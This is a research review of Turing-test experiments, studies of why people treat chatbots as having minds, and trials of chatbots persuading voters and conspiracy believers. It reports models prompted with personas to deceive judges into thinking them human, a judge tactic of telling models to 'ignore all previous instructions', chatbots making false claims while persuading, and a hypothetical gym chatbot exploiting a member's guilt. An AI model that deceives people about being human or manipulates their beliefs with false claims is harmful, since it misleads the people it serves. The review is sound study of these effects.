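The persona was a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. The models without the persona still received recent news, details of the game and instructions to convince the judge that they were human. Adding the persona doubled GPT-4.5's overall pass rate, from 36 to 73 per cent. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group, although it was among the most capable models of its day.

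GPT-4.5's 73 per cent is much stronger evidence than a score near 50. Judges chose the program over the real person as the human nearly three times out of four, so the conclusion doesn't depend on failing to find a difference. Strictly speaking, the judges could tell the two apart but labelled them wrongly. The scores of 42 and 47 per cent for models without a persona are more like PARRY's. Among Prolific participants, they were not significantly below chance, but each is based on only about 70 games.

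### What judges looked for

Turing imagined an interrogator who asks about chess, sums and poetry, but judges in the three-party test asked for knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games. They made small talk in 61 per cent and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half. The reasons they gave most often were the partner's writing style, such as a typo or a casual phrase, and how smoothly the conversation went, though some judges said they just had a feeling.

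Small talk was a poor way to identify the program. Judges were most accurate when they typed something strange or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions, a common way to get a language model to drop its role. Few judges tried either method, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Both methods would probably have broken the 1991 rule against trickery.

Judges also tended to be right when they identified a partner as human because it did not know something. One judge mistook Cynthia Clay, a human participant, for a program because she knew so much about Shakespeare. To pass as an ordinary person, a program has to hide most of its knowledge.

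Judges took ELIZA for the human 23 per cent of the time. Some were probably careless, but many gave sensible reasons for choosing it. One said that it had been sarcastic, and another didn't think an AI would be so rude. These judges reasonably expected a program to be polite and eager to help, like modern chatbots, but ELIZA dates from the 1960s and is neither. Their mistake is different from the ELIZA effect, because it doesn't involve seeing any understanding in ELIZA's replies.

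### Longer games and other countries

The five-minute games in the three-party test had a median of only eight messages, so judges might have caught on with more time. Duration also mattered in Weizenbaum's 1962 measure, which counted how long observers stay fooled as well as how many. Jones and Bergen therefore ran a further 396 fifteen-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Judges chose it over the real person in 59 per cent of games, and chose LLaMA in 56 per cent. ELIZA fell to 17 per cent.

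Temtsin and colleagues at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand analysed 37 Turing test games with no time limit and found that all but one judge identified GPT-4-Turbo as the program. They argue that earlier studies reported passes only because those studies departed from Turing's instructions, particularly by limiting the time.

The fifteen-minute games make it unlikely that time explains the whole difference. The two teams also used different models and very different prompts. The Canterbury team prompted GPT-4-Turbo to be a student and make grammatical mistakes, but also to answer in formal language and seldom ask a question back. Judges in the San Diego studies took formality as one sign of a machine. The Canterbury result is good evidence against that model with that prompt, but weaker evidence about what a better-chosen character could do without a time limit.

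A Finnish team expected Finnish language and culture to reveal a program. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. The model passed by the criterion the team had registered in advance. But the formula used for PARRY's interval gives a range of roughly 31 to 64 per cent for the rate of correct judgments, so the study can't rule out that Finnish judges have a modest advantage.

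### Judges who only read the transcript

Colby's judges read other people's interviews, and he assumed that they would do better by asking their own questions. Rathi, Bergen and Jones, in *Judging the Judges* (2025), tested this with students from a single university. Students who questioned a partner themselves were right 64 per cent of the time. Fifty others, who each read 50 of the resulting transcripts, were right 60 per cent of the time, a difference that was not significant. An earlier study by the same group had found a gap of 16 points, but its readers and questioners came from different populations.

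People who only read the conversations also took GPT-4o for a person more often when it had a persona. They did so 84 per cent of the time when it had instructions to write casually and make spelling mistakes, and 30 per cent of the time when its only instruction was to seem human. This matters for online forums, where far more people read an exchange than take part in it.

Language models are now better than people at telling programs from humans, at least when the programs are older models. In 2025 Rathi and colleagues found that GPT-4o judged transcripts no better than chance, because it called four out of five partners human. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models 557 pairs of conversations from the three-party test. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the conversation with the human 78 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 76 per cent, compared with 55 per cent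 for the original human judges.

The persona made these models less accurate too. Claude's accuracy was 96 per cent when the program had no persona and 59 per cent when it had one, compared with 69 and 40 per cent for human judges. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in the wording, stayed accurate in both conditions and scored 89 per cent overall. But it scored only 59 per cent on ELIZA, which the two language models identified every time. Hager and colleagues point out that the newer models may have been trained on text from the older ones, so their advantage might not extend to programs of their own generation.

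All of these tests used typed text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) used spoken dialogue, and people were right 73 per cent of the time, while nine AI judges averaged 45 per cent.

### The role that excuses the answers

The successful programs, from PARRY to GPT-4.5, have played people whom a judge would not expect to give full, helpful answers. A paranoid patient may evade a question, a whimsical talker may ignore it, and a 13-year-old may not know the answer. The prompt that worked best for GPT-4 in 2023 described someone young and sassy who wrote in lower case, was bad at maths and was "not afraid to admit" knowing little.

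The roles given to PARRY and Goostman excused what the programs couldn't do, while GPT-4.5's persona helped hide what it could do. GPT-4.5 could have answered almost any question a judge was likely to ask, in perfect prose, which would have given it away. The persona gave it a reason to write less and show less knowledge. In the 2023 experiment, telling GPT-4 to make more spelling and grammar mistakes generally raised its pass rate, although some versions were tested in few games.

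Critics can dismiss the use of a persona as a trick, and Temtsin and colleagues note how closely the 2024 persona resembles Goostman's. Jones and Bergen reply that a program can't win a three-party test just by avoiding blunders, because it has to seem more human than the person it is compared with. That is a good answer to the objection that the persona merely lowered the judges' standards, since Goostman's excuses would be of limited use beside a fluent human. But the human participants had no coaching, and Jones and Bergen suggest that they might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

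Passing is also limited evidence of intelligence, because the same model passes or fails depending on a page of instructions about its persona, while its ability to reason stays the same. The test measures how well a program matches a judge's idea of a person, and that idea changes as people get used to new programs. In 1991, knowing too much about Shakespeare could make someone seem like a program, and by 2025 some judges thought ELIZA was human because it seemed rude.

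### Being fooled and being influenced

The pass rates in these experiments measure deception, not persuasion, because nobody tried to sell the judges anything or change their minds about anything except who was typing. Either can happen without the other. The vice president who mistook DOCTOR for Bobrow only got angry at it, while Weizenbaum's secretary wanted to be alone with it despite knowing it was a program.

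The gym chatbot from the start of this report could make a member feel guilty about her trainer even if she had been told it was software. Mistaking a program for a person matters more when the influence depends on there being a person, as in romance fraud or a crowd of invented supporters for a political cause. To measure how much the false belief adds, an experimenter would have to give people the same messages, tell only some of them that a program wrote the words, and compare what the two groups then believed or did.

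The laboratory figures may well understate how often programs can deceive people, as Jones and Bergen argue, because the judges were on guard. Knowing about language models or using chatbots often did not reliably help judges in Jones and Bergen's later tests. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans in a classic Turing test*, Jones advises people to be much less confident that a stranger online is human. The advice is sound, but following it also means doubting more real people. Judges in the 2024 test had already mistaken a third of the real people for machines.

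## Experiments on why people treat programs as if they had minds

Unlike judges in a Turing test, most chatbot users already know they are talking to a program, yet many still thank it or feel that it has listened. Psychologists have several explanations. People may respond to social cues automatically, whatever they believe about the machine. They may see a mind in it because they want company or want to predict what it will do next. Or their behaviour may depend mostly on whether they think they are talking to a person. Garfinkel's view, that users carry on with the habits of ordinary conversation, is closest to the automatic explanation.

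### Politeness to a computer

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, communication researchers at Stanford, repeated the experiments behind well-known findings about how people treat each other, with a computer in place of one of the people. They called their theory Computers Are Social Actors (CASA). One of the original findings is that people are kinder about someone's work when that person asks for their opinion than when a third party does. Reeves and Nass (1996) reported that people are polite to computers in the same way.

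In the experiment, each student read 20 facts about American life on a computer and then took a 12-question test. The computer marked the test and displayed praise for its own teaching as it went through the answers. The student then rated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. The program used the words "this computer", never "I", and had no face or voice. Students who answered on the same computer gave it an average score of 5.6, compared with 4.5 from those who answered on the other one. Politeness towards the programmer can't easily explain the difference, because the same people had presumably programmed both machines.

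Reeves and Nass used evolution to explain why people respond socially to computers. For most of human history only living things behaved socially, so the brain never needed a way to suppress social reactions to anything else. They thought the response was automatic and applied to everyone, including people who used computers every day.

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 participants, following the original scripts. Both groups gave an average score of 5.7. The original study had only ten students in each group and found a gap of roughly one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for this kind of experiment. The new study could have missed an effect of up to about a third of a standard deviation, but not one close to the size of the original.

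Heyselaar's explanation is that the novelty has worn off. A computer that commented on your answers was strange in the early 1990s but ordinary by 2022. Her experiment did not vary novelty, so it can't rule out that the first result was largely luck. In a study with ten people per group, only a very large difference reaches statistical significance, so significant results from such studies tend to be exaggerated. The novelty explanation also fits poorly with findings on robots. In 2020, Leichtmann and Nitsch failed to reproduce with robots the politeness that Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) had reported in *Are People Polite to Computers?*, although few people at that time had lived with a robot long enough to get used to it.

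Heyselaar also suggests a possible explanation that would partly support the theory. People now assume that computers share data, so participants may have been polite to both machines because they thought the first would have access to what they typed on the second. The scores fit this explanation quite well, since both groups in 2022 were about as generous as the polite group in the original study. But comparing Dutch students with Stanford students from thirty years earlier is risky, and nobody asked the participants what they assumed.

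*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, published in August 2026, predicts that CASA will hold for language models because they are still emerging. If novelty is the reason, the effect should be fading now that more than a billion people use them. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* provides a little evidence that it is. The paper describes a near-repeat of a 2019 experiment on brands' chatbots. In the repeat, a personal, conversational style still gave people a stronger sense of social presence, but the effects were generally smaller than in the original.

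### The same words from a person and from a program

If social responses were fully automatic, people should respond the same way whether or not they think they are typing to a person. Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation* (2003), tested this with 130 students. Each student imagined being stranded in the desert after a plane crash and ranked twelve salvaged items, such as a mirror and a flashlight, by how useful they would be for survival. The student then discussed the items one at a time with a partner by text. The experimenters told some students that the partner was a computer program and others that it was the student in the next room. In both cases, a program picked the replies from the same script based on the rankings, not on what the student typed.

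Two coders who did not know what the students had been told counted remarks that concerned the relationship: compliments, advice, questions that deferred to the partner, self-disclosure and sarcasm. Students who thought they were writing to a person made an average of 11.9 such remarks, compared with 2.8 for those who thought they were writing to a program. The first group also wrote about a quarter more words per comment. One of them told the supposed person, "I definitely would be thankful to have you by my side".

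The script came in a deferential version and a bossy one, which included lines such as "Put it higher." Students who had described themselves as assertive answered the bossy script with an average of nearly three hostile remarks when they thought a person was giving the orders, but stayed calm when they thought it was a program. Students rated the partner as equally expert under either label, so the difference doesn't come from thinking the program knew less.

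This is strong evidence against the simplest form of CASA. It doesn't rule out a social response to programs, since 2.8 remarks is more than none, though some of those remarks may well be habits that come with using language. It also doesn't test persuasion, because the researchers analysed what students wrote, not how far they changed their rankings.

Other experiments with labels had similar results. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people worked harder to engage or appease an interviewer if they thought it was human. In *Applying social cognition to feedback chatbots*, participants judged feedback attributed to either a chatbot or a human teacher, and thought the chatbot less benevolent. But they also thought the feedback giver more benevolent when the wording was polite rather than direct, so people seem to respond to both how a message is worded and who they think sent it.

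The label also affects whether people feel heard. Yin, Jia and Wakslak reported in 2024 that replies from a language model made people feel more heard than replies from other people, but that this advantage shrank when the label revealed the source. In a series of experiments by Rubin and colleagues, with more than 6,000 participants in all, people rated AI-written replies as more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had written them. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, rather than ones that showed an understanding of the situation. Zhao (2025) set out to repeat one of these experiments in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*.

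That last detail makes sense, because an accurate summary of somebody's problem is useful whoever writes it. "I'm so sorry, that must hurt" matters partly because another person gave it time and attention, and the label takes that away. Weizenbaum's secretary knew from the start that she was typing to a program. These experiments suggest that she would have responded more strongly to a person who typed DOCTOR's lines, but they can't explain why she wanted to be alone with the program.

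### Wanting company and wanting control

People differ a good deal in how readily they see minds in things, and the same person does it more on some days than others. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, proposed three factors to explain the variation:

- Available knowledge: people know far more about being human than about being anything else, so they fall back on that knowledge when they meet something unfamiliar, especially if it looks or sounds human.
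- The wish to predict: treating a thing as if it had intentions gives people a way to explain what it does and guess what it will do next.
- The wish for company: people who lack human contact may look for it elsewhere, for example in pets, gadgets or gods.

In *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (2010), Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues tested whether the wish to predict how a machine will behave leads people to treat it as if it had a mind. They asked 49 students how often their computers went wrong and how far the machines seemed to "have a mind of their own". Students who reported more problems tended to give higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.52, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In a second group of 63 students, who answered a question about beliefs and desires, the correlation was 0.34.

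People with unreliable computers may differ in other ways, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They described 30 gadgets to 32 people and varied whether each one behaved predictably. One was Clocky, a furry alarm clock that would either run away or jump on its owner when they pressed snooze. The owner could program which it did in the predictable version, but couldn't tell which it would do in the unpredictable one. Participants credited the unpredictable gadgets with more of a mind, intentions and emotions, rating them 2.02 on average against 1.69 for the predictable ones, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7. Even the unpredictable gadgets therefore scored near the bottom of the scale.

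In a follow-up, the team scanned the brains of 23 people as they rated the gadgets. According to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, the task activated areas that people use to think about other people's mental states. Epley thinks this suggests that talk of a gadget's mind may be more than a metaphor. The scans do suggest that participants were thinking about minds, but the task asked them how much of a mind each gadget had, and someone can think about that and decide it has none.

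The link with loneliness has held up less well. Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024), in *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, repeated earlier work by Epley's group with 885 Americans and found little or no sign that lonelier people anthropomorphise more. They did find that people attributed more of a mind to gadgets they felt less able to control, which supports the idea that people anthropomorphise because they want to predict how things will behave. The loneliness result is somewhat ambiguous because, as the team notes in *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter #750*, their correspondence with the journal's reviewers, many answers were at the bottom of the scale and questions meant to measure the same thing were only weakly related.

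A study of a companion chatbot suggests that loneliness may be the wrong thing to measure. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Among the 78 who finished the three weeks with Replika, loneliness on the first day had almost no correlation with how much they later anthropomorphised the chatbot (0.03). But agreement with statements such as "I want or need someone to talk to right now" had a correlation of 0.40.

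Loneliness and the wish for company are different measures. Someone who has been lonely for years may have stopped expecting anything from company, while someone with plenty of friends may want to talk tonight. Some players credited even the word games with a bit of a mind, perhaps as opponents, but the wish for company didn't predict who did (0.07). So the result for Replika isn't just due to some people giving high answers to every question. However, the researchers could not assign people to want company, and whatever makes someone want it might also make them see a mind in a chatbot.

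### Which cues make a language model seem to have a mind

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in fluent text, much as people see faces in clouds. It lists fluent dialogue, socially responsive language and personalisation that resembles memory among the features that make computation look like understanding or care. These risks are plausible, but experimenters have tested some much better than others.

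In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025) had 123 South Koreans read 99 passages by Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, and rate how conscious each one made the AI seem. The researchers also scored every passage on eight features to find which ones went with higher ratings for each reader. The features predicted the ratings of 82 readers. Of these, 39 gave higher ratings to passages in which the model reflected on itself, and 35 gave higher ratings to passages in which it expressed emotions of its own. Displays of knowledge mostly lowered the ratings. Similarly, in the Turing tests, knowing too much made a partner look like a machine.

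The passages differed in many ways at once, so the study can't prove that any one feature caused the ratings. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) reviews evidence that seems to contradict the study. When an AI says outright that it is sentient, people's beliefs hardly change, because they take the statement as pretence. Both findings can be right, since a reader may think that a passage about the fear of being switched off sounds more conscious than one about photosynthesis and still believe that the AI isn't conscious in either case.

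The largest experiment to vary the design of the chatbot itself was Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues' *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), in which 2,400 people in six countries chatted with versions of GPT-4o. The most humanlike version had a name and a human emoji, varied its response speed, wrote informally, and was warm and curious about the user. The least humanlike had a robot emoji and a neutral, factual tone. People rated the most humanlike version 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale from machine-like to humanlike, but no higher on consciousness, intelligence or competence. They sent it more messages but did not entrust it with more points in a game that measured trust.

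The same researchers had earlier asked 1,100 people in ten countries what made a chatbot feel human or not. About a third mentioned how the conversation flowed, a quarter mentioned whether the chatbot understood their point of view, and nearly as many mentioned its speed. Fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness. The chats lasted about four minutes and covered everyday topics such as food, so people might answer differently after months with a companion chatbot.

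Describing AI in humanlike terms appears to have little effect on how people see it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) compared people's ratings before and after they read about language models in either humanlike or plain terms, and found small, similar changes in both groups. Presenting a model as a companion may have a larger effect. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that it changes which mental abilities people attribute to the model.

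The evidence on voice and memory is weaker. Nass's laboratory found the politeness effect with both talking and silent computers, but those results later failed to replicate. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used only text and think that a voice might produce stronger reactions. None of these experiments isolated the effect of memory, though a chatbot that asks about last week's job interview surely seems more like a friend than one that remembers nothing from earlier conversations.

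### How many people think chatbots are conscious

The share of people who think programs have minds ranges from almost none to most, depending on the survey. The table gives results published in 2024 and 2025, starting with a study by Colombatto and Fleming.

| Source | Who answered | What they rated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* | Members of the public | ChatGPT's capacity for experience, 0 to 100 | Median 16; a third ruled it out |
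| Dreksler and colleagues | 825 US adults | Chance that any AI now has subjective experience | Median 5% |
| Dreksler and colleagues | 582 AI researchers | The same | Median 1% |
| Kang and colleagues | 123 South Koreans | Likelihood that Claude 3 Opus is conscious, 1 to 5 | 46% chose 4 or 5 |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | 1,100 people in ten countries | The chatbot they had just used, on a 5-point scale | 75% rated it "conscious" |

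Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked the most careful question, in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. They explained that subjective experience means perceiving and feeling things, such as pleasure or pain, from one's own point of view, and then asked for a probability. The 75 per cent comes from a quick rating after a friendly chat, and many people may take "conscious" to mean only alert to what they said. Kang and colleagues' participants had read 99 passages chosen to bring out such impressions. Although the high figures are evidence of what people will tick on a survey, the low ones are therefore better evidence of what they believe on reflection. Both sets of figures come from surveys done before the models of 2026, so opinion may have shifted.

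All of these figures are also hard to interpret because, as *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out, a person can say that a chatbot is conscious without believing it. A driver can likewise call her car stubborn without believing that it has a mind. People also imply consciousness indirectly, for instance by saying that a chatbot "cares", and they may say things in private that they would never post in public.

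Familiarity with language models does not seem to make people less likely to think they are conscious. In Kang and colleagues' sample, people who knew more about the models, or used them more often, thought it more likely that the models were conscious, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.31. Weizenbaum had hoped for the opposite, that explaining a program would dispel its magic. The sample was small, though, and finding chatbots lifelike may lead people to use them and read about them more.

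Dreksler and colleagues also asked which jobs an AI could do at human level without subjective experience. Most of the public thought it would need subjective experience to be a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. Most AI researchers didn't think it was necessary for any job on the list. As models get better at such work, people who think it requires subjective experience will have to change their minds or conclude that the models feel something.

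### Does "ELIZA effect" still name a mistake?

Calling a reaction the ELIZA effect implies that the user overestimated the program, so whether the label fits depends on how much the program understands. ELIZA's source code is enough to answer that question, but people disagree about how much language models understand, partly over facts and partly over what "understanding" means.

The philosopher John Searle made the best-known case against machine understanding in 1980. He imagines himself locked in a room with baskets of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the shapes listed as the reply, and passes them back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running a program also only manipulates symbols by their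 shape, so running a program can't be enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

The main objection, the systems reply, is that Searle in the room is only one component, like the processor in a computer. Nobody claims that the processor understands Chinese. If anything does, it is the whole system of man, rulebook and notes. Searle answered that even if he memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics reply that his head would then hold two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese, and that asking the first tells us nothing about the second.

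The argument depends on whether the man's ignorance carries over to the system he is part of. Searle seems to me to assume that it does, without showing it.

His argument also yields no prediction about what programs can do, because he assumes that the room's answers are perfect. A language model's performance therefore can't refute or support it.

The claim that language models are mere pattern matchers is different, because it can be tested. ELIZA can reply only if someone has written a template for the reply. If language models worked the same way on a larger scale, they should fail whenever nobody has written down anything close to the answer. In 2026 they solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, with proofs that other software checked step by step. The models could not have copied the answers from any text, and a long proof fails if a single step doesn't follow. One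 can still call this pattern matching, but then the term covers much of what mathematicians do and no longer contrasts with understanding.

People who say a current model understood their question are often right, even by Weizenbaum's stricter test of whether it can draw valid conclusions. They can also be wrong, because models still make things up in the same confident tone they use for correct answers, so it is safer to judge a model's understanding separately for each task.

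None of this shows that a model feels anything or cares about the person typing. Others can check a model's competence by its results, but the main evidence for its feelings is usually its own words. A system that has learned from human writing would produce sentences about sympathy and worry whether or not it felt them, and the company can make the same model tender or brisk with an instruction. This makes the words poor evidence of experience, though it doesn't prove that there is none. Participants in the experiments already seem to judge competence and feelings separately. They did not see a warmer chatbot as more competent, and they saw a more knowledgeable one as less conscious.

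"It cares about me" can also mean simply that the chatbot reliably acts for the user's good. Researchers can check this without settling whether the chatbot is conscious, by looking at what it does when the user's interests conflict with the company's. ELIZA could not have exploited anyone's trust by itself, because it did not understand what people told it. A model that understands why a user is lonely can use that knowledge to help her or to keep her from logging off.

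## Experiments on changing users' beliefs and choices

A ten-minute conversation with a chatbot can move people's political opinions by about ten points on a 100-point scale. Researchers know this from randomised experiments in which participants rate their agreement with a statement, talk to a chatbot that has instructions to win them over, and then rate the statement again. A control group has no such conversation, or chats with the program about something harmless. The effect is the difference between the groups:

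effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

An average effect of ten points could mean that everyone moved by ten points, or that one person in five moved by 50 and nobody else moved at all.

### What makes a political chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could have left after two exchanges and still been paid. The table shows how much several changes to the chatbot added to its persuasive effect.

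| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o in place of an earlier one of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Sending the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (openly available models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

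The two versions of GPT-4o differed mainly in the further training that OpenAI had given them. The researchers trained a second model on some 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how far each draft reply would shift the user's opinion, and the software sent the draft predicted to shift it most. This raised the effect of a small model, of the kind that can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the earlier GPT-4o. So a group that can't afford the largest models could still build a persuasive chatbot.

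Tailoring arguments to each user, which many people had feared, never added as much as one point to the chatbots' persuasive effect. The researchers gave some models the user's opinion and reasons, and in some versions also the user's age, gender and party. The psychological techniques of reframing an issue in terms of the user's moral values and asking open questions about the user's experiences worked less well than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

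The most persuasive chatbots made the most factual claims. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This is a correlation across conditions, since the researchers did not assign chatbots an exact number of claims.

Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate, but the later GPT-4o's share fell from 78 to 62 per cent when it was told to use facts. A model that has to produce many facts probably runs out of accurate ones. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, since one model made more of them when the researchers told it to make things up, but became no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

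Hackenburg's team also estimated that a chatbot combining all the most effective settings would have an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, of which six or seven would be inaccurate. In an average condition, the effect was 9.4 points, and the chatbot made about one inaccurate claim per conversation.

A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36 to 42 per cent of the original shift. A conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. In the United States, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly better than a generic one. The two teams' findings are fairly similar on tailoring but differ on interaction, though a smaller study can easily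 miss an effect of three points.

### Voters in three elections

Opinions about single policies may be easier to shift than a choice between candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested this before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. They randomly assigned people to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

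Petrova (2025) reports in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* that about six minutes of conversation with a chatbot moved preferences in the United States by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. People who talked to Kamala Harris's chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her than people who talked to Donald Trump's. The corresponding figure for Trump was 2.2, and in Canada and Poland the figures ranged from about 6 to 10. Each figure combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates, so it overstates the effect of either one alone. The American effects may have been smaller because voters already knew a lot about Harris and Trump.

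Facts mattered less consistently in these experiments than in the British ones. In Canada, the chatbot arguing for Pierre Poilievre raised his support by 7.2 points when it could use facts and by 2.5 points when its instructions prohibited them. For his opponent, Mark Carney, and for both Polish candidates, the researchers found no clear difference in voting intentions between the two versions.

The chatbots had instructions to stay truthful, but those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. In the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) suggest that persuasion by AI can exploit imbalances in the models' information. About a third of the shift remained more than a month later, according to an online summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. The voting results cover only intentions,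 and Nature Asia (2025) points out that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

### Debates with and without personal data

In an earlier experiment, personal data seemed to matter much more until the researchers corrected a calculation. For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side for about ten minutes against another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the debate proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

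Compared with an ordinary human opponent, GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2 per cent. This is not a rise of 81 points in the probability. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose that 30 per cent of people who debate another person end up agreeing with their opponent's side:

1. The odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43.
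2. An increase of 81.2 per cent makes them 0.43 × 1.812 = 0.78.
3. The new probability is 0.78 ÷ (1 + 0.78) = 0.44.

So the share would rise from 30 to 44 per cent. Salvi and colleagues also estimate a 64.4 per cent chance (1.812 ÷ 2.812) that GPT-4 with personal data is more persuasive than a human opponent, excluding ties, which are common on a five-point scale. In a simpler analysis, the advantage was 0.36 points on that scale.

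Without personal data, GPT-4's small advantage over people could have been due to chance. The original article reported that personal data made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive, with a P value of 0.04, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) corrected the P value to 0.07, which is above the threshold. The experiment is compatible with both a large benefit from personal data and no benefit, so it no longer conflicts with the small benefit found in the British experiments.

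In every other condition, participants tended to become more convinced of the side they had argued. A more persuasive opponent may therefore sometimes have only limited how much participants persuaded themselves.

### Chatbots against professional persuaders

Salvi's human debaters were ordinary paid volunteers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) chose much stronger human opponents for the chatbots and offered top prizes of £1,000. In four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with chatbots or human persuaders. The first three experiments measured opinions on British policy.

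| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | Chatbots' lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and had eight hours of paid preparation. In coaching, they practised against the chatbot that had beaten them and looked at what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then made about 50% more claims than before, but were not significantly more persuasive.

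A chatbot's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. This is good evidence that the advantage comes from the amount of text, but length, speed and the number of claims all changed together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

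In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A chatbot raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a control conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity raised it by 7 pence. The experiment measured real behaviour, but the sum was small and participants had only just earned it. The canvassers may well also be more persuasive when speaking than when typing.

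The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 who re-rated their opinions after a median of ten months, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the chatbot nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

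### Conspiracy beliefs

Chatbots can also use facts to make people's beliefs more accurate. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence in three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker who examined 128 of the chatbot's claims rated 127 true and one misleading.

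Researchers then asked whether people had listened because a machine seemed impartial. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations also worked when participants thought the AI was human. For conspiracy theories about health, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concluded that chatbots were effective despite being seen as AI, not because of it.

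The same method can also make people's beliefs less accurate. Hackenburg and Wagner's team cite research in which chatbots persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. Costello's chatbot made beliefs more accurate because the researchers had told it to argue against conspiracy theories and because it had plenty of true evidence to use.

### Is a flood of facts manipulation?

Suppose a member asks to cancel, and the gym's chatbot replies with 22 claims about exercise and health, six of them false. She can read them all and is free to disagree. The message doesn't use guilt or a false deadline, so it looks more like persuasion than manipulation.

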